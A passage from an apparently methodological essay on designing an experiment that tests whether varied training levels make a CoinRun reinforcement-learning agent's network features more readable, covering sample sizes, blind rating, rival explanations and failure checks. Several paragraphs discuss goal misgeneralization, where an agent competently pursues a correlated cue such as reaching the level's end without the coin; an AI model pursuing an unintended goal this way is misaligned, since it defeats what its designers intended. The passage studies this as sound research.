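| 0 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 12.2 | 8.7 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 16.8 | 11.9 | 33 |
| 1 | 22.4 | 15.8 | 44 |

The last column is 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison. The comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. When *ρ* is 1, rating eight features is no better than rating one.

The original CoinRun ratings suggest that the table may be pessimistic. After averaging the two researchers' ratings, the scores of the two networks trained on each number of levels differed by 1 to 21 points. This implies a standard deviation between runs of about 7 points, so 20 runs per setting could detect a difference of about 6 points. But there were only seven pairs of networks, and the researchers seem to have given partial credit, which reduces the spread.

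In either case, 40 runs should be enough to detect a rise of about 64 points in layer 2b, which is the difference between 100 and 100,000 levels in the original experiment. They may be too few for a small change in layer 1a. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for models that have already had some training, uses the standard formula for the number of runs per setting:

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

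Here *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *Δ* is the difference to detect. If *σ* is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per setting and detecting a 2-point difference takes 99. If *σ* is 7 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 31. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that such calculations can be inaccurate when the data don't meet the test's assumptions. The data here could fail to meet them if most scores are close to 0% or 100%.

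Training more networks reduces the standard error more than rating more features does. With *ρ* at 0.2, doubling the number of runs would reduce it by 29%, while rating 32 features per run instead of eight would reduce it by 13%. The simplest sound analysis is to average each run's eight ratings into one score, then compare the two groups of 20 scores.

Averaging over cells can also hide cases where the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose generated sprites raise the readability of layer 1a by 40 points with 100,000 layouts and not at all with 100. The average effect would be 20 points, which is wrong for both groups. The designer should check whether the effect of one factor differs between the settings of another. However, the standard error of that difference is twice that of the average effect, at 11.2 points even if all ratings are independent.

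### Rating the features blind

Forty runs, with eight features from each of five convolutional layers, give 1,600 features. Two raters who each spend a minute on every feature would need about 53 hours in total. The designer should decide the number of ratings in advance. The CoinRun team instead stopped once the trend seemed clear.

Raters should see features from all the runs in random order, illustrated with the same test screens. They shouldn't see graphs of the value function over time, which gave the CoinRun raters a clue to the number of training levels. Each rater should also judge features from every cell, so that a lenient rater raises all the scores equally. Adding features from untrained networks would show how often people find a meaning in random weights.

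Written criteria make the judgments more consistent. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asked raters whether they could easily and unambiguously apply a description to new examples. "Agent explicitly states unit locations using coordinate format" was a good description, and "agent shows complex reasoning patterns" was a bad one. For CoinRun, "responds to saws" would meet this criterion, but "responds to danger" would not. Raters should separately judge whether the feature's effect on the agent's actions makes sense.

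Three factors and five layers give 15 comparisons. If no factor had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 54%. The designer should therefore write down the most important predictions before training.

### What the competing explanations predict

The diversity hypothesis has at least three rivals. Readability might depend only on how well a network generalizes, whatever kind of variation made it do so. It might depend on what the task requires. Or the architecture might determine which layers are readable, with the training data making little difference. For this design, they predict:

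| Explanation | Early (layer 1a) | Middle (layer 2b) | Late (layer 4a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity hypothesis | Clearer with generated sprites | Clearer with 100,000 layouts; coin and wall easier to separate with random coins | No clear change, because the rules never vary |
| Generalization alone | Clearer in any cell with higher scores on new levels | The same | The same |
| Task need | No change if a few pixels still identify each object | Clearer with 100,000 layouts; clear coin features only with random coins | Clearer with random coins, because the agent has to choose a route |
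| Architecture | Hard to read in every cell | The most readable layer in every cell | Hard to read in every cell |

The middle layer is the least useful for choosing between these explanations, because three of the four predict that its features become clearer with more layouts. It still gives some evidence against the strictest version of task need, since the original agent had a readable coin feature there even though its coin was always at the end.

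Generated sprites and the early layer provide a better test of whether diversity matters apart from generalization. The designer could compare agents trained on fixed sprites with agents trained on generated ones, using only agents that score equally well on the same set of new levels. If layer 1a is clearer in the agents trained on generated sprites, generalization alone can't explain the difference. If it is equally unclear in both groups, the generated sprites may still have allowed a shortcut, so the designer should check whether a few pixels are enough to tell a coin from a saw.

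The late layer requires a decision before training about whether random coins vary the agent's plans as well as the positions of objects. Otherwise, someone could argue either way afterwards and count any result as support for the diversity hypothesis. The table treats coin position as variation in objects. Testing the architecture explanation properly would take more runs with a deeper network, for example five with 100 layouts and five with 100,000.

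### Signs that something has gone wrong

| Problem | How it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has memorized its levels | The predicted value rises smoothly, and features respond to scenery | Swap the backgrounds of two levels |
| The agent has a separate solution for each colour scheme | The same scene gets different predicted values in different colours | Redraw one episode in many colours |
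| Training on varied graphics causes failure on plain ones | Agents trained with generated sprites do badly with the original ones | Test every agent on the original sprites |
| The agent relies on a correlated cue | It reaches the end of the level without the coin | Move the coin, then repeat with an invisible one |
| The measure misses a feature | A channel looks meaningless, but removing it lowers performance | Remove channels that raters couldn't read |

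The CoinRun agent has no memory, so it can only use what is on the screen to estimate how much of a level is left. If its predicted value changes when the designer swaps the background, it has probably memorized the levels.

If the network learns separate solutions for different colours, one remedy is to penalize differences in its last hidden layer, as Slaoui and colleagues did. When they penalized differences in the network's output instead, as another team had proposed, stronger penalties made training worse. A designer testing the diversity hypothesis should leave the hidden-layer penalty out of the main 40 runs, because the experiment would then change the training objective as well as the data.

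A designer who tests only on new generated sprites can easily miss that an agent fails on plain graphics, as the camera-only Jaco agents did. Including the original sprites in some training episodes might prevent this failure.

The designer should compare success rates on levels with moved coins against a baseline. In *CoinRun*, a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of such levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so only about 3.6 points of the score suggest that the standard agent was looking for coins. The designer should also count deaths separately from missed coins, as Langosco and colleagues did. They argue that an agent needs varied training to become skilled enough to pursue the wrong goal competently. Agents trained on 100 layouts might miss fewer coins at the end of new levels because they die before they get there.

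Attribution maps can also mislead. In two groups of Jaco agents trained without randomization, adding a red cube lowered the success rate by over 70 points. A map for one group strongly highlighted the cube but a map for the other barely did, so someone relying on them would have expected very different results. Dai and colleagues found that ablating a channel could improve an agent's performance when it was already doing badly under unfamiliar conditions. The designer should therefore run ablations on familiar screens as well as changed ones.

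*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that agents that differ only in their random seed can also score equally well on ordinary levels but behave differently on changed ones. The designer should report all five runs in a cell and not drop an odd one without a good reason.

*Goal Misgeneralization* suggests estimating how many of the properties that stay fixed in training cause the agent to pursue the wrong goal when they change. The designer could start with the list from step 2, removing the wall, the white trails and the speed display one at a time, and in the next round of training vary whichever ones caused failures. The designer should hold back some changed inputs until the end, because repeated revisions can otherwise fit the environment to its own tests.

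According to the survey, tests that combine familiar values in new ways are easier than tests that use values outside the training range, and tests that use entirely new kinds of things are hardest. An agent that fails against a new type of enemy may still have good features for familiar enemies.

### What the extra variation costs

More variation usually makes training slower. In Slaoui and colleagues' cart-pole game, an agent trained on an eighth of all possible background colours learned more slowly than one trained only on white. An agent trained on half of all colours also ended with lower scores.

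This can bias the comparison. If every run has the same number of steps, the agents with generated sprites may be less fully trained when the runs end. Their early layers might then look unreadable because they need more training, and the designer could mistake this for evidence against the diversity hypothesis. By saving each network at several points, the designer could compare agents at equal scores as well as at equal numbers of steps.

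Adding variation gradually can help. The survey describes one method that adjusts the range of randomization based on the agent's performance. Another first trains an agent on mild changes, then uses it to teach a second agent under stronger ones. Zhu and colleagues gave their agents written help with reading images and gradually removed it. But if only some cells use such a schedule, the experiment can't separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of the variation.

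Some variation lowers performance because it produces levels that make little sense. *Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation* (2021) tested this with agents that had to act and speak to achieve goals in generated worlds. Agents trained from scratch on completely random worlds scored 0.017 on a test of all goals, while those trained on worlds from a more careful generator scored 0.155. In a platform game, the equivalent would be levels with coins that nobody can reach or saws that block the only path, which the designer should discard before training.

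Variation can also remove information that the agent needs. If the sprite generator repaints the speed display, an agent without memory can't tell how fast it is moving. If the generator draws coins and saws from the same range of shapes and colours, a yellow disc may be a coin in one episode and a saw in the next, and no feature could distinguish the two. The agent needs some consistent difference between them, and will probably learn to rely on it. If saws always have teeth but come in every colour, the agent has a reason to learn a feature for teeth, but if they are always grey, a feature for grey may be enough.
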